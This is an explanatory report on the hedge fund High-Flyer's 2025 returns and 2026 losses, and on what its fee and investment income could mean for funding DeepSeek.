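# High-Flyer's 2025 fund returns and the funding of DeepSeek

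## High-Flyer and how it came to pay for DeepSeek

High-Flyer (幻方量化) is a hedge fund firm in Hangzhou, China, that uses machine-learning models to invest in Chinese shares. It created and funded DeepSeek, the AI laboratory whose cheap, openly published models became known around the world in January 2025. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, co-founded High-Flyer and runs DeepSeek.

High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, according to PaiPaiWang (私募排排网), a Shenzhen data firm that ranks Chinese hedge funds. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) linked the returns directly to DeepSeek, since a good year for the funds could mean more cash for the laboratory. Li Minghong, investment director at the Shanghai firm E Tiger Private Fund Partners, told Bloomberg that Liang "now certainly has more money to support a bigger team" and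 to buy computing power.

When the report came out, DeepSeek had not yet taken money from outside investors, and it was unclear whether a hedge fund could keep paying for a leading AI laboratory alone. The 56.6% return isn't enough to tell, because most of a fund's gain belongs to its investors. What High-Flyer can spend depends on its fees and any money of its own in the funds.

### Quant funds and their fees

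A quantitative (quant) fund trades on the output of statistical or machine-learning models, while a traditional fund relies on a portfolio manager's judgement. High-Flyer has sold two kinds of quant fund, which respond very differently to market moves.

An index-enhanced fund holds a wide spread of shares to follow a stock index, but gives extra weight to those the model rates highly. Its return is the index's return plus an excess return, the amount that stock selection adds or subtracts (China Securities Journal, 2022). Managers differ in how closely they follow the index. One Shanghai manager told the newspaper that the firm held 600 to 1,000 stocks to track the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized Chinese companies, while more aggressive rivals might hold only 100 to 200. A narrow portfolio can beat or trail the index by a wide margin. Xia Fan, a vice-president of the investment platform Xueqiu,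 warned in the same article that very large excess returns often come from looser limits on a fund's exposure to particular industries or company sizes.

A market-neutral fund holds a similar basket of shares but also sells index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller when the index falls. Suppose the index drops 20% and the chosen shares drop 15%. The index-enhanced fund loses 15%. The market-neutral fund loses 15% on its shares but makes 20% on its futures, so it gains roughly 5% before costs. If the index rises 30% and the shares rise 40%, the index-enhanced fund makes 40% and the market-neutral fund makes about 10%.

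The manager of either kind usually earns a management fee and a performance fee. The management fee is a yearly charge on assets under management (the clients' money it invests), due even when the fund loses money. The performance fee is a share of the gains. It often comes with a high-water mark, a rule that the manager earns the fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak.

A hypothetical fund starts with 100 million yuan and charges 1% a year plus 20% of gains, the rates Li assumed for High-Flyer in the Bloomberg report. In year one its investments rise 50%, to 150 million yuan. The manager collects 1 million for management and 10 million for performance, leaving 139 million, which becomes the high-water mark. In year two the fund loses 20% and the manager collects only the management fee, about 1.4 million, leaving roughly 110 million. In year three the fund gains 25%, reaching about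 137 million, but the manager earns no performance fee because the fund is still below 139 million.

The manager in this example earns 11 million yuan in the first year and about 2.5 million in the next two combined. Fee calculations vary by contract, and High-Flyer's terms may well differ from Li's assumption. Still, such income is much more uneven than the costs of a laboratory, which has to pay its researchers every month.

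### Growth and retreat

Liang and two Zhejiang University classmates, Xu Jin and Zheng Dawei, began trading Chinese shares in 2008. None of them had worked abroad or at a trading institution, which was unusual for founders of Chinese quant funds, according to a Bloomberg profile that TechCentral carried in January 2025. They tried discretionary trading and arbitrage (profiting from price gaps between related assets) before settling on a systematic approach in 2015.

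High-Flyer runs its funds through two registered managers. The founders set up Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management, also known as Jiuzhang (九章), in 2015, and Ningbo High-Flyer Quantitative Investment Management Partnership in February 2016, which is why some accounts date High-Flyer to 2015 and others to 2016. News reports use the names loosely, and a story about "Zhejiang High-Flyer" is often about the whole business.

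The founders' early model used share prices and trading volumes. High-Flyer dates its first trade by a deep-learning algorithm (one that uses many-layered neural networks) to 21 October 2016, and says it moved all its trading to such algorithms in 2017. The Bloomberg profile says the firm's products began using machine learning a year later. The results attracted investors. A 2020 brochure claimed that the firm's flagship CSI 500 product had beaten the index by a combined 120 percentage points over three years.

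High-Flyer's assets under management passed 100 billion yuan in August 2021, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine that lists the firm with Jiukun, Minghong and Lingjun as the "four heavenly kings" of Chinese quant investing. Other figures for that year are slightly lower. Bloomberg's profile gives more than 90 billion yuan, and Fortune (2025) gives more than $13.79 billion at the end of 2021, or about 88 billion yuan at the exchange rate of the time. But Shen and Li (2022), writing for Reuters in the first week of January 2022, still put the total at roughly 100 billion yuan. Most likely, it rose above 100 billion yuan for a while and then slipped.

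It slipped because the funds lost money. From September 2021, losses spread through China's quant industry, where too many managers were running similar strategies. Wang (2023) reported in *大胆创新还是“病急乱投医”* that some products at High-Flyer and other leading managers fell more than 20% from their peak. Hedgeweek, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that High-Flyer's funds lost over 11% on average in the last quarter of 2021, the worst result among the 28 largest Chinese quant managers.

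In December 2021 the firm apologised to investors, telling them "We feel deeply guilty." It said that its AI had mistimed some trades and had performed poorly when prices swung widely. Shen and Li reported that it also blamed crowded trades in an industry that was growing too fast. High-Flyer's own 100 billion yuan had been part of that growth. The firm stopped accepting new money and said that it would shrink, a reduction that Bloomberg (2021) described as temporary. Three months later its marketing head took the unusual step of advising clients who could not tolerate the volatility to withdraw their money.

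High-Flyer didn't stop raising outside money completely, or not at once. In July 2022 it registered four new funds that tracked single-industry indices, an odd choice for a quant manager, since a model then has fewer shares to choose from. Wang found that by 3 February 2023 the new-energy fund had lost 17.43%, the other three had gained or lost less than 3%, and two of the four trailed their index. Liang said in May 2023 that the quant business "doesn't raise much more money from the public anymore", so it may still have been raising some. Bloomberg reported without qualification in 2026 that High-Flyer stopped taking outside money for its funds "a few years ago". Existing clients could keep their money in the funds.

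High-Flyer retreated again in 2024. A market-neutral fund loses money when index futures rise faster than the shares it holds, and that autumn Chinese stocks surged so abruptly that investors who had sold futures had to buy them back at ever higher prices. In October High-Flyer announced that it would wind down its market-neutral products and concentrate on long-only funds, which own shares and don't bet against the market. That left index-enhanced funds as its main business, and exposed its clients' returns and its own performance fees to nearly all of the Chinese stock market's rises and falls.

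Bloomberg estimated that High-Flyer's assets under management had fallen to around 60 billion yuan by January 2025. A year later, after the 56.6% return, Bloomberg put them at more than 70 billion, the best current figure for the firm's size at the time of the ranking. A 56.6% gain on 60 billion yuan would have produced about 94 billion, so either clients withdrew a lot of money during 2025 or at least one of the estimates is rough.

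High-Flyer was several times bigger than the 10 billion yuan given in some reports. That figure is the threshold for PaiPaiWang's category of large managers. The Chinese journalist Yu Lili wrote in May 2023 that the firm had reached 100 billion yuan in 2021, so another account is wrong to date that peak to 2025.

### DeepSeek and its one backer

High-Flyer was doing AI research well before it had an AI laboratory. It founded an AI company in 2019, and by 2021 it had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, far more than its trading required. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), a rare interview published by the Chinese outlet Waves in May 2023, Liang said that "just a few cards would be enough" for purely quantitative investing. The other chips were for research, which Liang attributed to curiosity about how far AI could go.

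WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces DeepSeek to Fire-Flyer, High-Flyer's deep-learning research branch. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would move beyond investing and pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence in every area. It named the new organisation DeepSeek in May, and Huxiu's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026) says the company was formally founded in July. Liang wanted a separate company because large language models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer initially lent DeepSeek some staff, and DeepSeek used High-Flyer's computers.

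When Yu asked where the research money would come from, Liang said that High-Flyer, "as one of our funders", had an adequate research and development budget. He added that the firm gave hundreds of millions of yuan to charity each year and could redirect that if necessary. DeepSeek's money therefore came from High-Flyer's business earnings, since the tens of billions of yuan under management belonged to clients and Liang could not spend them on chips.

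The phrase "one of our funders" suggests that Liang expected others. When Yu pointed out that seriously trying to train large models seemed to require at least $300 million, Liang replied that DeepSeek was talking to possible backers. Its talks with venture capitalists had not gone well. Venture funds eventually have to sell their stakes to repay their own investors, so they wanted products on the market soon. DeepSeek meant to put research first and publish most of its results, and Liang admitted that he probably couldn't make a commercial case for basic research. In 2023, then, DeepSeek had looked for outside money and found that the terms didn't suit it, a milder position than the flat refusal of venture capital that people later attributed to Liang.

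Liang sounded more settled a year later, when Waves interviewed him again in July 2024, after DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the interview into English. Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term financing plans and that "money has never been the problem for us." The problem, he said, was the American ban on exports of advanced chips to China. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require alliances and more capital, Liang answered that more investment does not necessarily bring more innovation, because otherwise the big companies would already have all the innovation.

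Both points have some merit. Extra cash was of limited use to a Chinese laboratory that could not legally buy the best chips, and DeepSeek, with only one backer, had just unsettled much larger competitors. But Liang was describing what DeepSeek needed in mid-2024, when High-Flyer could cover it. The argument about control was more durable, because it still applies when a laboratory's costs rise. According to Huxiu, Liang held off outside investors for so long to keep their commercial timetable away from the research.

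On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. It matched leading American systems on a number of tests, and anyone could download and modify it. The money for R1 came from earlier years, when High-Flyer's assets were shrinking. The year in which its funds returned 56.6% had barely begun. On Monday 27 January, with DeepSeek's app at the top of the iPhone download charts, US investors feared that advanced AI might need far less hardware than they had assumed. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day and the Nasdaq index fell 3%, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025). The sell-off erased close to $1 trillion of market value across Nvidia and other technology companies in the US and Europe. Would-be investors soon came to Liang with offers, but he was turning them away, according to Nover's *DeepSeek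 says no to outside investment — for now*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

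## How the 2025 return was measured, what produced it and how it reversed in 2026

The 56.6% return is an average over ten products. Bloomberg reported on 12 January 2026 that two products run by co-founder Xu Jin gained 58.6% on average, and eight run by chief executive Simon Lu (Lu Zhengzhe, 陆政哲) gained 56%. A simple average of all ten is about 56.5%, which matches the published figure within rounding, so PaiPaiWang seems to have weighted each product equally, regardless of how much money it held.

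The lack of weighting probably matters little here, because the averages for Xu's and Lu's products are so close that shifting money between the two groups would hardly change the result. Missing products are a bigger concern. PaiPaiWang can rank only products whose managers share data with it, and the pool shrank in 2025 after regulators tightened disclosure rules. High-Flyer was managing more than 70 billion yuan, and outsiders can't tell how much of that was in the ten products or how the rest performed.

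Bloomberg did not say whether the returns were before or after fees. Chinese funds normally publish a unit value, the price of one unit of the fund, after subtracting the management fee. Some managers also subtract performance fees from the unit value, while others collect them by cancelling some of the client's units, which leaves the published value unchanged. If High-Flyer cancelled units and charged 20% of the whole gain, a client in an average product earned about 45%, not 56.6%.

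### High-Flyer against its rivals

High-Flyer came second among Chinese quant managers running more than 10 billion yuan. Lingjun came first with 73.5%, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder’s High-Flyer ranks among China’s top hedge-fund firms* (2026). Chinese quant funds averaged 30.5%, more than double the average for their global rivals, and their long-only strategies averaged 35%. The long-only average is the fairer comparison for High-Flyer because the overall average includes hedged funds, which don't profit much from a rising market. High-Flyer beat the long-only average by more than 21 percentage points.

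Yuki Li (2026), in *China private investment funds achieved 25% return in 2025*, gave PaiPaiWang's figures for 9,934 Chinese private funds of every type. Their median return was 18.78%, but a minority of very good results pulled the mean up to 25.68%.

Lu also ranked first among the top quants for risk-adjusted returns on stock strategies, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.8 as of 19 December (Hedgeweek, *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform*, 2026). A Sharpe ratio is a fund's return minus the return on a risk-free asset, divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of the fund's returns. Bloomberg's article mistakenly printed the ratio as "2.8%", but dividing one percentage by another gives a plain number.

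A ratio of 2.8 is very high. With Lu's 56% return and an assumed risk-free return of 1.5%, it implies volatility of about 19.5% a year, or between 5% and 6% a month. (A ratio of 2.8% would imply volatility of nearly 2,000% a year.) But the ratio reflects only the swings during the period measured, and 2025 was a favorable year. In July 2026 one of Lu's products lost almost four times the implied monthly volatility.

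### How much came from the market

An index-enhanced fund gets its index's return whether or not its model works, so the index's return must be subtracted to measure what the model added. In 2025, the CSI 300, which covers China's largest listed companies, rose about 18%. The CSI 500 rose about 30%, and the CSI 1000, which covers smaller companies, rose about 27%. The 2025 returns of High-Flyer's individual products are not public, so the table applies the firm's average return to each type of product.

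| Index followed | Index return in 2025 | Excess return if the product gained 56.6% |
|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | about 18% | about 39 points |
| CSI 500 | about 30% | about 26 points |
| CSI 1000 | about 27% | about 29 points |

The CSI 500 row matters most because five of the seven High-Flyer products named in Chinese news reports in the second half of 2026 follow that index. A typical High-Flyer product therefore got a little over half of its 2025 gain from the market's rise and the rest from the difference between its portfolio and the index.

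Most rivals beat their indices too. Huxiu, using China Securities Journal data, put the average index-enhanced product's 2025 return at 45.08%, of which 16.75 points were excess return. In December 2025 the financial news service Zhitong Caijing (智通財經) reported that 91% of 833 quant long-only products had beaten their indices by the end of November, and that the average excess return across all 833 was over 17 points. High-Flyer's 26 points were therefore about nine more than the average manager's, which is a good result but much less remarkable than a 56.6% return sounds.

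Market conditions in 2025 helped quant funds generally. At a conference that Zhao and Wu (2025) covered in *论道2026年A股市场 三大重点方向值得关注*, Lü Jieyong, founder of the quant manager Pingfanghe, called 2025 a relatively easy year for quants because sentiment and trading activity had improved. Li Renyu of Changjiang Asset Management pointed to heavy trading and the strength of small, fast-growing companies. Li also said that CSI 1000 enhanced-index mutual funds had a median excess return of only about 7 percentage points by the end of October. Because mutual funds have to stay closer to their index than private funds do, some of the private funds' larger excess return may have come from straying further from the index, for example by holding a higher proportion of technology shares.

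### Whether DeepSeek helped the funds

High-Flyer had a very good year in 2025, the same year DeepSeek became famous. DeepSeek could have helped by giving High-Flyer better trading tools or by pushing up the prices of shares that High-Flyer owned. High-Flyer could also have picked good shares without any help from DeepSeek.

There is little evidence that DeepSeek gave High-Flyer better trading tools. The two companies shared people and computers at the start, but High-Flyer was trading with deep learning years before DeepSeek existed, and Liang saw no direct connection between large language models and finance. High-Flyer has not announced that it trades on a DeepSeek model. Even if it does, its rivals can also download DeepSeek's published models, and Lingjun returned 73.5% without owning an AI laboratory. DeepSeek may have helped in small ways, such as writing code or sorting through news,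 but no public evidence shows an effect on returns.

DeepSeek more plausibly contributed to High-Flyer's returns by raising share prices. Yuki Li attributed part of the 2025 rally to Chinese breakthroughs in AI and new energy, which reversed pessimism about the country's technology companies. The ChiNext index of growth companies in Shenzhen rose about 50%. DeepSeek's R1 was the best known of those breakthroughs, so it probably raised the value of High-Flyer's portfolio, along with that of every other fund that owned Chinese technology shares.

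How much DeepSeek contributed to the rally is unknown, but it did not cause all of it. By the end of 2025 the largest holding of Chinese mutual funds was Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical components for data centres. *头号重仓股易主 公募持续掘金AI主线* (Wan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the funds held 78.4 billion yuan of it and that it had been their biggest purchase for three consecutive quarters. Zhongji Innolight does well when technology companies spend heavily on data centres, and R1 had briefly made investors doubt that they would need to.

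The rest of the return, the roughly nine percentage points by which High-Flyer beat the average index-enhanced product, came from its own choices. It could have picked good companies across the whole market or bet more heavily on technology. Both approaches produce similar returns while technology stocks are rising, but their returns differed in July 2026.

### The July 2026 loss

The first half of 2026 was still profitable, though stock selection had already weakened. Index-enhanced products gained 16.25% on average, according to Huxiu, but only 3.11 points of that was excess return. High-Flyer was doing better than most. One of Lu's products, 幻方量化信淮500指数专享19号7期 ("Xinhuai 500"), follows the CSI 500. It lost 21.77% in July and ended the month down 3.84% for the year, so it had been up about 23% at the end of June.

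Li Na (2026) reported in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* that all nine High-Flyer products displayed on PaiPaiWang fell more than 20% in July, with the worst losing 22.15%. The losses left eight of them down for the year and the ninth up 0.04%.

Losses were widespread across the quant industry in July 2026. Only 4% of more than 1,300 quant products made money and long-only quant funds lost 17% on average, according to data in CFi's *DeepSeek创始人量化基金7月暴跌超20%* (2026), while the CSI 1000 fell nearly 20%. Huxiu put the average loss of index-enhanced products at around 20%. High-Flyer did somewhat worse than either average. Some large rivals were also in a better position after July. At Jiukun, 14 of 15 displayed products were still up for the year, as were 13 of 14 at Yanfu. The Shanghai manager Wenbo did worse than High-Flyer on some products, losing 42.7% on one.

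Most explanations centre on crowded momentum trades. A momentum model buys shares that have recently risen, expecting them to keep rising for a while. In early 2026 those were mostly technology shares, and because quant managers use similar data and methods, many owned the same ones. According to Huxiu, outside shocks, profit-taking and new listings that drew money away from existing shares started the fall in prices, and quant funds then made it worse. Falling prices switched the momentum signal from buy to sell at many firms at once. Stop-loss rules, which force a fund to cut its holdings after a set loss, added to the selling, which pushed prices down further and triggered more sales.

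Investors were complaining that managers had bought too much technology. An unnamed quant manager told Li Na that a fund's risk depends on how volatile its bets are as well as on their size. The volatility of the momentum factor (the shared movement of recently strong shares) rose to several times its previous level in July, so a fund with the same tilt as in June could have been running several times the risk.

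In *2024 25年度中国量化投资白皮书* (2026), an industry survey, 70% of quant firms thought that excess returns from Chinese shares were shrinking. The most common explanation, chosen by 42%, was crowding, meaning that strategies had become too alike and too much money was chasing too few opportunities.

High-Flyer's returns suggest that it was heavily invested in the crowded trades. Its CSI 300 product, 九章幻方沪深300量化多策略1号, lost 21.63% in July, according to Yang (2026), in *节后A股持续调整，量化私募普遍回撤，稳博投资有产品年内亏28.39%！但斌凌晨发文*. Xinhuai 500 lost almost exactly the same percentage, although one product follows the country's largest companies and the other follows mid-sized ones. Their returns stayed close afterwards, with gains of 8.22% and 7.38% in August and losses of 1.93% and 1.97% in September.

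High-Flyer's CSI 300 product must have trailed its index by at least 10 points in July. The index cannot have fallen by close to 21% that month, because even in October, its worst month in more than a decade, it fell by less than the 11% that funds following it lost.

The most likely explanation is that High-Flyer's products share many of the same bets, whichever index they follow, and that in mid-2026 those bets leaned heavily towards technology shares that had recently done well. High-Flyer does not publish its holdings, so this is an inference from returns. If it's right and the portfolio looked similar a year earlier, part of the 2025 excess return came from a technology bet. In *超额收益大缩水，3万亿量化私募求解阿尔法困局* (2026), an unnamed industry source told China Securities Journal that among other quant funds, the managers with the best excess returns in the first half were hurt the most afterwards,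 because a tilt towards technology caused both.

### October and after

The recovery in August only partly offset the earlier losses, and by the end of September Xinhuai 500 had climbed back to a gain of about 1% for the year. Fund managers at firms with over 10 billion yuan under management averaged 7.07% over the same nine months, according to PaiPaiWang data in Wallstreetcn's *百亿级私募基金经理前三季度平均收益率7.07%*, though the average includes managers who pick shares by judgement.

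The market then fell again. By mid-October, six of High-Flyer's nine displayed products were down for the year, with Xinhuai 500 down the most, at 8.08% as of 16 October, according to China Economic Net's *下半年大幅回撤 量化巨头幻方旗下9只基金6只年内转亏* (2026). More products may have been down, because some had not updated their values for several days while prices were falling.

Two weeks later the loss had more than doubled. Xinhuai 500 fell 19.59% in October and was down 18.61% for the year as of October 30, China Economic Net reported in *每日经济新闻：幻方量化部分产品大幅回撤 单月跌超15%* (2026). Four other High-Flyer products lost between 18.75% and just over 19% that month.

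This time High-Flyer was well behind its peers. Long-only quant funds lost 13.93% on average in October, according to Caixin's *全球六成对冲基金10月亏损 中国私募股票策略跌超一成* (2026). Funds following the CSI 1000 lost 16.7%, as Hedgeweek reported in *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026), and fell further than the index. High-Flyer's CSI 1000 product lost more than 19%, so its excess return for the month was clearly negative.

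Jiao Bing, a researcher at the fund distributor Geshang, told Liang Xiaoxuan (2026), for *单周最大回撤超30%，部分私募产品年内收益告负*, that July's fall was a sharp sell-off of overpriced computing and semiconductor shares within China. In October, Jiao said, pressure also came from abroad, from rising US bond yields, worrying inflation data and a worldwide fall in technology shares, and Chinese prices fell more slowly on thin trading.

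Thin trading hurts quant funds in particular because they trade so much. With fewer buyers and sellers, each order moves the price further against the fund, which reduces its excess return. Quant funds also had far more money to trade. Jiao told China Securities Journal that over a trillion yuan had flowed into quant stock strategies in a year and a half.

The table tracks 100 yuan invested in Xinhuai 500 at the start of 2025 through both years. The product's own 2025 return isn't public, so the table uses the 56% average for Lu's products that year. It ignores any performance fee not deducted from the unit value.

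| Period | Return in the period | 2026 return to date | Value of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 56% | | 156 yuan |
| January to June 2026 | about 23% | about 23% | 192 yuan |
| July 2026 | -21.77% | -3.84% | 150 yuan |
| August 2026 | 7.38% | about 3% | 161 yuan |
| September 2026 | -1.97% | about 1% | 158 yuan |
| October 2026 | -19.59% | -18.61% | 127 yuan |

The client was still 27% ahead after 22 months, less than half the headline return for 2025. Anyone who bought the product at the end of June 2026 had lost about 34% and would need a gain of roughly 51% to break even.

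The market partly rebounded in November. In the first week, the CSI 500 rose 5.28% and the CSI 1000 rose 5.59%, but all the main types of index-enhanced quant fund trailed their indices, according to CFi's *市场反弹指增跑输指数 超额收益集体为负* (2026). Research reports that CFi summarised attributed this to models that adjusted too slowly when the market changed direction.

The latest figure for High-Flyer itself comes from a blogger's post on the finance site JRJ, *李蓓业绩差？私募产品大回撤，幻方批量跌超20%，龙旗有产品暴跌40%* (2026), which reported that the firm's products were generally down more than 20% for the year on 29 November. It also quoted an investor who complained of seriously negative excess returns. The post deserves less trust than the October data because it did not list returns product by product, but its figure is plausible because Xinhuai 500 was already down 18.61% a month earlier. Mutual funds that invest mainly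 in shares lost much less, nearly 10% over the first eleven months by the Wind index in Yicai's *公募基金前11个月业绩出炉* (2026). A 20% loss for 2026 would leave the client in the table with about 125 yuan.

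## How much of the return became money High-Flyer could spend

A fund's gain belongs to its investors. The 2023 regulation on private funds from China's State Council (*私募投资基金监督管理条例*) makes a fund's assets legally separate from the manager's own. A manager that diverts fund assets can forfeit the proceeds and be fined up to five times that amount. The regulation also bars funds from running a lending business. A High-Flyer fund could in principle buy shares in DeepSeek, but the shares would belong to the fund's investors. The fund would also have to inform them and follow its contract's procedure for deals with related parties.

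Money can reach High-Flyer and Liang in three ways. Clients pay fees to the two managers. The managers can pay dividends to their owners from their profits. High-Flyer, Liang and their colleagues can also invest their own money in the funds and keep the gains.

Liang indirectly holds 76.2126% of the Ningbo manager and directly holds 85% of Jiuzhang, according to company records in Huxiu's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026). If dividends follow ownership, he would receive most of any dividend from either company. He doesn't need a dividend to support DeepSeek, because High-Flyer can pay for research directly from its fee income, as it did in DeepSeek's early years.

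### The $700 million estimate

Li Minghong of E Tiger Private Fund Partners told Bloomberg that the 2025 returns could have brought High-Flyer more than $700 million in revenue. He assumed a 1% management fee and a 20% performance fee. Bloomberg did not publish his calculation, but a simple one comes close to his figure.

Suppose the 70 billion yuan Bloomberg reported was the total at the end of 2025, every fund gained 56.6%, and clients neither added nor withdrew money. The funds would then have started the year with 70 ÷ 1.566, or about 44.7 billion yuan, and gained 25.3 billion. A 20% performance fee on that gain would be about 5.1 billion yuan, and a 1% management fee on the average balance of about 57 billion would add nearly 0.6 billion. High-Flyer's revenue would be about 5.6 billion yuan, or $800 million at 7 yuan to the dollar.

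This calculation is only an illustration, because High-Flyer's fee terms and cash flows are not public. The same method gives $700 million if the funds ended the year with about 61 billion yuan. The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in billions of yuan unless marked.

| Assumption | Performance fee | Management fee | Total | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 5.1 | 0.6 | 5.6 | $800 million |
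| Performance fee on excess return only | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 | $410 million |
| All funds start 20% below their high-water mark | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 | $490 million |
| Insiders own a third of the funds and pay no fees | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 | $540 million |
| Funds start with 60 billion yuan and clients withdraw money only at the end of the year | 6.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 | $1.1 billion |

An index-enhanced fund's contract can limit the performance fee to the excess return, so that clients don't pay the manager for a rise in the index. The second row assumes such a limit and uses the 26-point excess return of an average High-Flyer product that followed the CSI 500. High-Flyer's revenue would then be about half the basic figure.

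A high-water mark could also have reduced the fees on any fund that had not recovered from the losses of late 2021. A fund still 20% below its peak at the start of 2025 would have had to gain 25% before it owed a performance fee.

But most of the older products had probably recovered by then. Huxiu gives PaiPaiWang's average returns for High-Flyer as 56.55% over one year, 85.15% over three years and 114.35% over five. If all three periods end in December 2025 and cover similar products, a typical product was already about 37% above its January 2021 value when 2025 began. It would have been below its high-water mark only if it had an earlier, higher peak. Clients who bought after the 2021 losses would have had lower high-water marks and paid a fee on more of the gain.

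The size of the funds is uncertain too. Xu Xing (2026), in *从梁文锋到王琛*, reported an industry estimate that High-Flyer was managing close to 140 billion yuan, or even more, by July 2026. The estimate is based on the shareholdings behind managers' applications for newly listed shares and leaves out cash. Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund* gives 80 billion yuan for about the same time. Xu also wrote that no Chinese quant manager was estimated to manage more than 100 billion yuan at the end of 2025. If High-Flyer managed just under that amount, the basic calculation would give revenue of about $1.1 billion.

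The 56.6% gain is the average of only ten products, so individual funds may have gained more or less. Zheng (2026), in *Nearly 200 Funds Owned by DeepSeek's Founder Sign Up*, counted 194 High-Flyer funds among the applicants for shares in a single company in July 2026. Many of these funds may follow the same strategy for different clients, in which case their returns would be similar.

Several of these assumptions could be wrong at once. If High-Flyer charged its performance fee only on excess return and insiders owned a third of the money, revenue would be below $300 million. Li's figure is reasonable for the terms he assumed, but actual revenue could plausibly be from about $300 million to a little over $1 billion.

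### High-Flyer's own money in the funds

Insiders' money in the funds lowers High-Flyer's fee revenue but can greatly increase what High-Flyer and Liang have to spend. Xu wrote that the firm's reported size may include its own money and that of related parties, and that people in the industry have long believed its own share is quite high. No public source gives the percentage.

If insiders own a third of the funds, as in the table, fee revenue falls by about 1.9 billion yuan, but they earn about 8.4 billion yuan on their own investments. As a group, they end up far richer than if clients had owned everything. Under the basic calculation's assumptions, insiders' investment gains exceed High-Flyer's fee revenue once they own more than about 18% of the funds.

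This makes the insiders' share the most important missing number. If it is small, the 56.6% return mattered to DeepSeek mainly through fees, but if it is large, Li's estimate leaves out most of the money. Liang invested 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek in 2026, more than three times the fee revenue in the basic calculation, so he must have had other sources of money. These could include his own holdings in the funds, profits from earlier years, or loans.

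Investment gains are less secure than fees because later losses can erase them while the money stays in the fund. Suppose insiders had 10 billion yuan in the funds at the start of 2025. At the average return, they would have had about 15.7 billion by December. If they had then left it in a product that did as badly as Xinhuai 500, it would have fallen to about 12.7 billion by the end of October 2026. That fall would not have reduced a performance fee collected in December 2025.

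### Revenue, profit and Liang's income

High-Flyer has to cover its costs before it can spend its fee revenue on DeepSeek or pay a dividend. It employs researchers, engineers and traders, whose bonuses usually rise in a good year, and it needs market data and computers for trading. Banks and brokers that sell funds to their customers often keep part of the fees. The profit is also taxable, and the tax may differ between Jiuzhang and the Ningbo manager because in China a company pays income tax itself, while the partners in a partnership pay it on their shares of the profit.

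The size of these costs is unknown because neither manager publishes accounts. The 2023 regulation requires managers to have their funds audited, but the results go to the investors, and an audit of a fund doesn't show what its manager earned after costs.

Some reports skipped these steps. Crossing the River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, an English summary of an article from the Chinese site 36Kr, says that the 2025 return generated "over US$700 million in personal income for Liang". That would be true only if High-Flyer had no costs, nobody paid tax and Liang owned the whole business. In January 2026, Hedgeweek had correctly described the figure as an estimate of the firm's revenue under standard fees.

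Huxiu's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026) repeats hearsay that High-Flyer makes a profit of about 5 billion yuan a year, which probably reflects a similar mistake. Five billion yuan is almost exactly $700 million, so the rumour looks like Li's revenue estimate converted into yuan and mislabelled as profit. Calling it a yearly figure is also misleading, because Li was estimating revenue for an exceptionally good year.

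### The CXMT shares

The stock market debut of CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker, caused the same confusion on a smaller scale. In July 2026 High-Flyer's funds bought about 20.2 million CXMT shares at the offer price of 8.66 yuan, for roughly 175 million yuan. It was the largest allotment among more than 100 Chinese private fund managers, according to Hedgeweek's *DeepSeek founder’s hedge funds secure biggest private allocation in CXMT IPO*. The shares rose 466% on their first day, giving the funds a paper gain of about 820 million yuan. By 5 August the price had reached 54.30 yuan, and Huxiu put the gain at 924 million yuan, assuming the funds had sold none of their shares.

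The Standard's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng scores 820 mln yuan profit from Changxins surge* (2026) credits the first-day gain to Liang in its headline, but the article says the profit belonged to funds he managed. Huxiu calculated his personal gain as about 724 million yuan by multiplying the funds' gain by his stakes in the two managers. But those stakes entitle him to a share of the managers' profits, not to the CXMT shares, which belong to the funds' investors.

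If the managers charged a 20% performance fee on all 924 million yuan, they would collect about 185 million. Liang's share would be about 145 million before costs and tax, a fifth of Huxiu's figure. He would also gain from any fund units he owned personally, but that gain would depend on his holdings in the funds, not his stakes in the managers.

Even 145 million yuan is probably too high. Managers charge performance fees on the value of a whole fund, so a profit on one stock doesn't earn a fee if the rest of the fund loses more. CXMT listed in July, when High-Flyer's displayed products fell more than 20%. A 20% loss on 70 billion yuan is 14 billion, about 17 times the first-day gain on CXMT.

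DeepSeek has made at least one stock market investment of its own. When the robot maker Unitree listed in August 2026, High-Flyer's funds and DeepSeek both bought shares, Channelchek reported. The funds' shares, worth an estimated $5.8 million before trading began, belong to the funds' investors. DeepSeek can keep the proceeds from selling its own shares, but it agreed to hold them for 36 months.

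### Fee income in a losing year

Performance fees make up about 90% of High-Flyer's 2025 revenue in the basic calculation. In a year when no fund reaches a new peak, High-Flyer would earn only the management fee. At 1% of 70 billion yuan, that is 0.7 billion yuan (about $100 million), an eighth of the 2025 total. High-Flyer would still have to pay its staff and run its trading systems before it could give anything to DeepSeek.

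High-Flyer can count on substantial management fees every year, however much the market swings, but not on substantial performance fees. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* claimed in June 2026 that it earns both every year, and the July losses followed within weeks of that claim.

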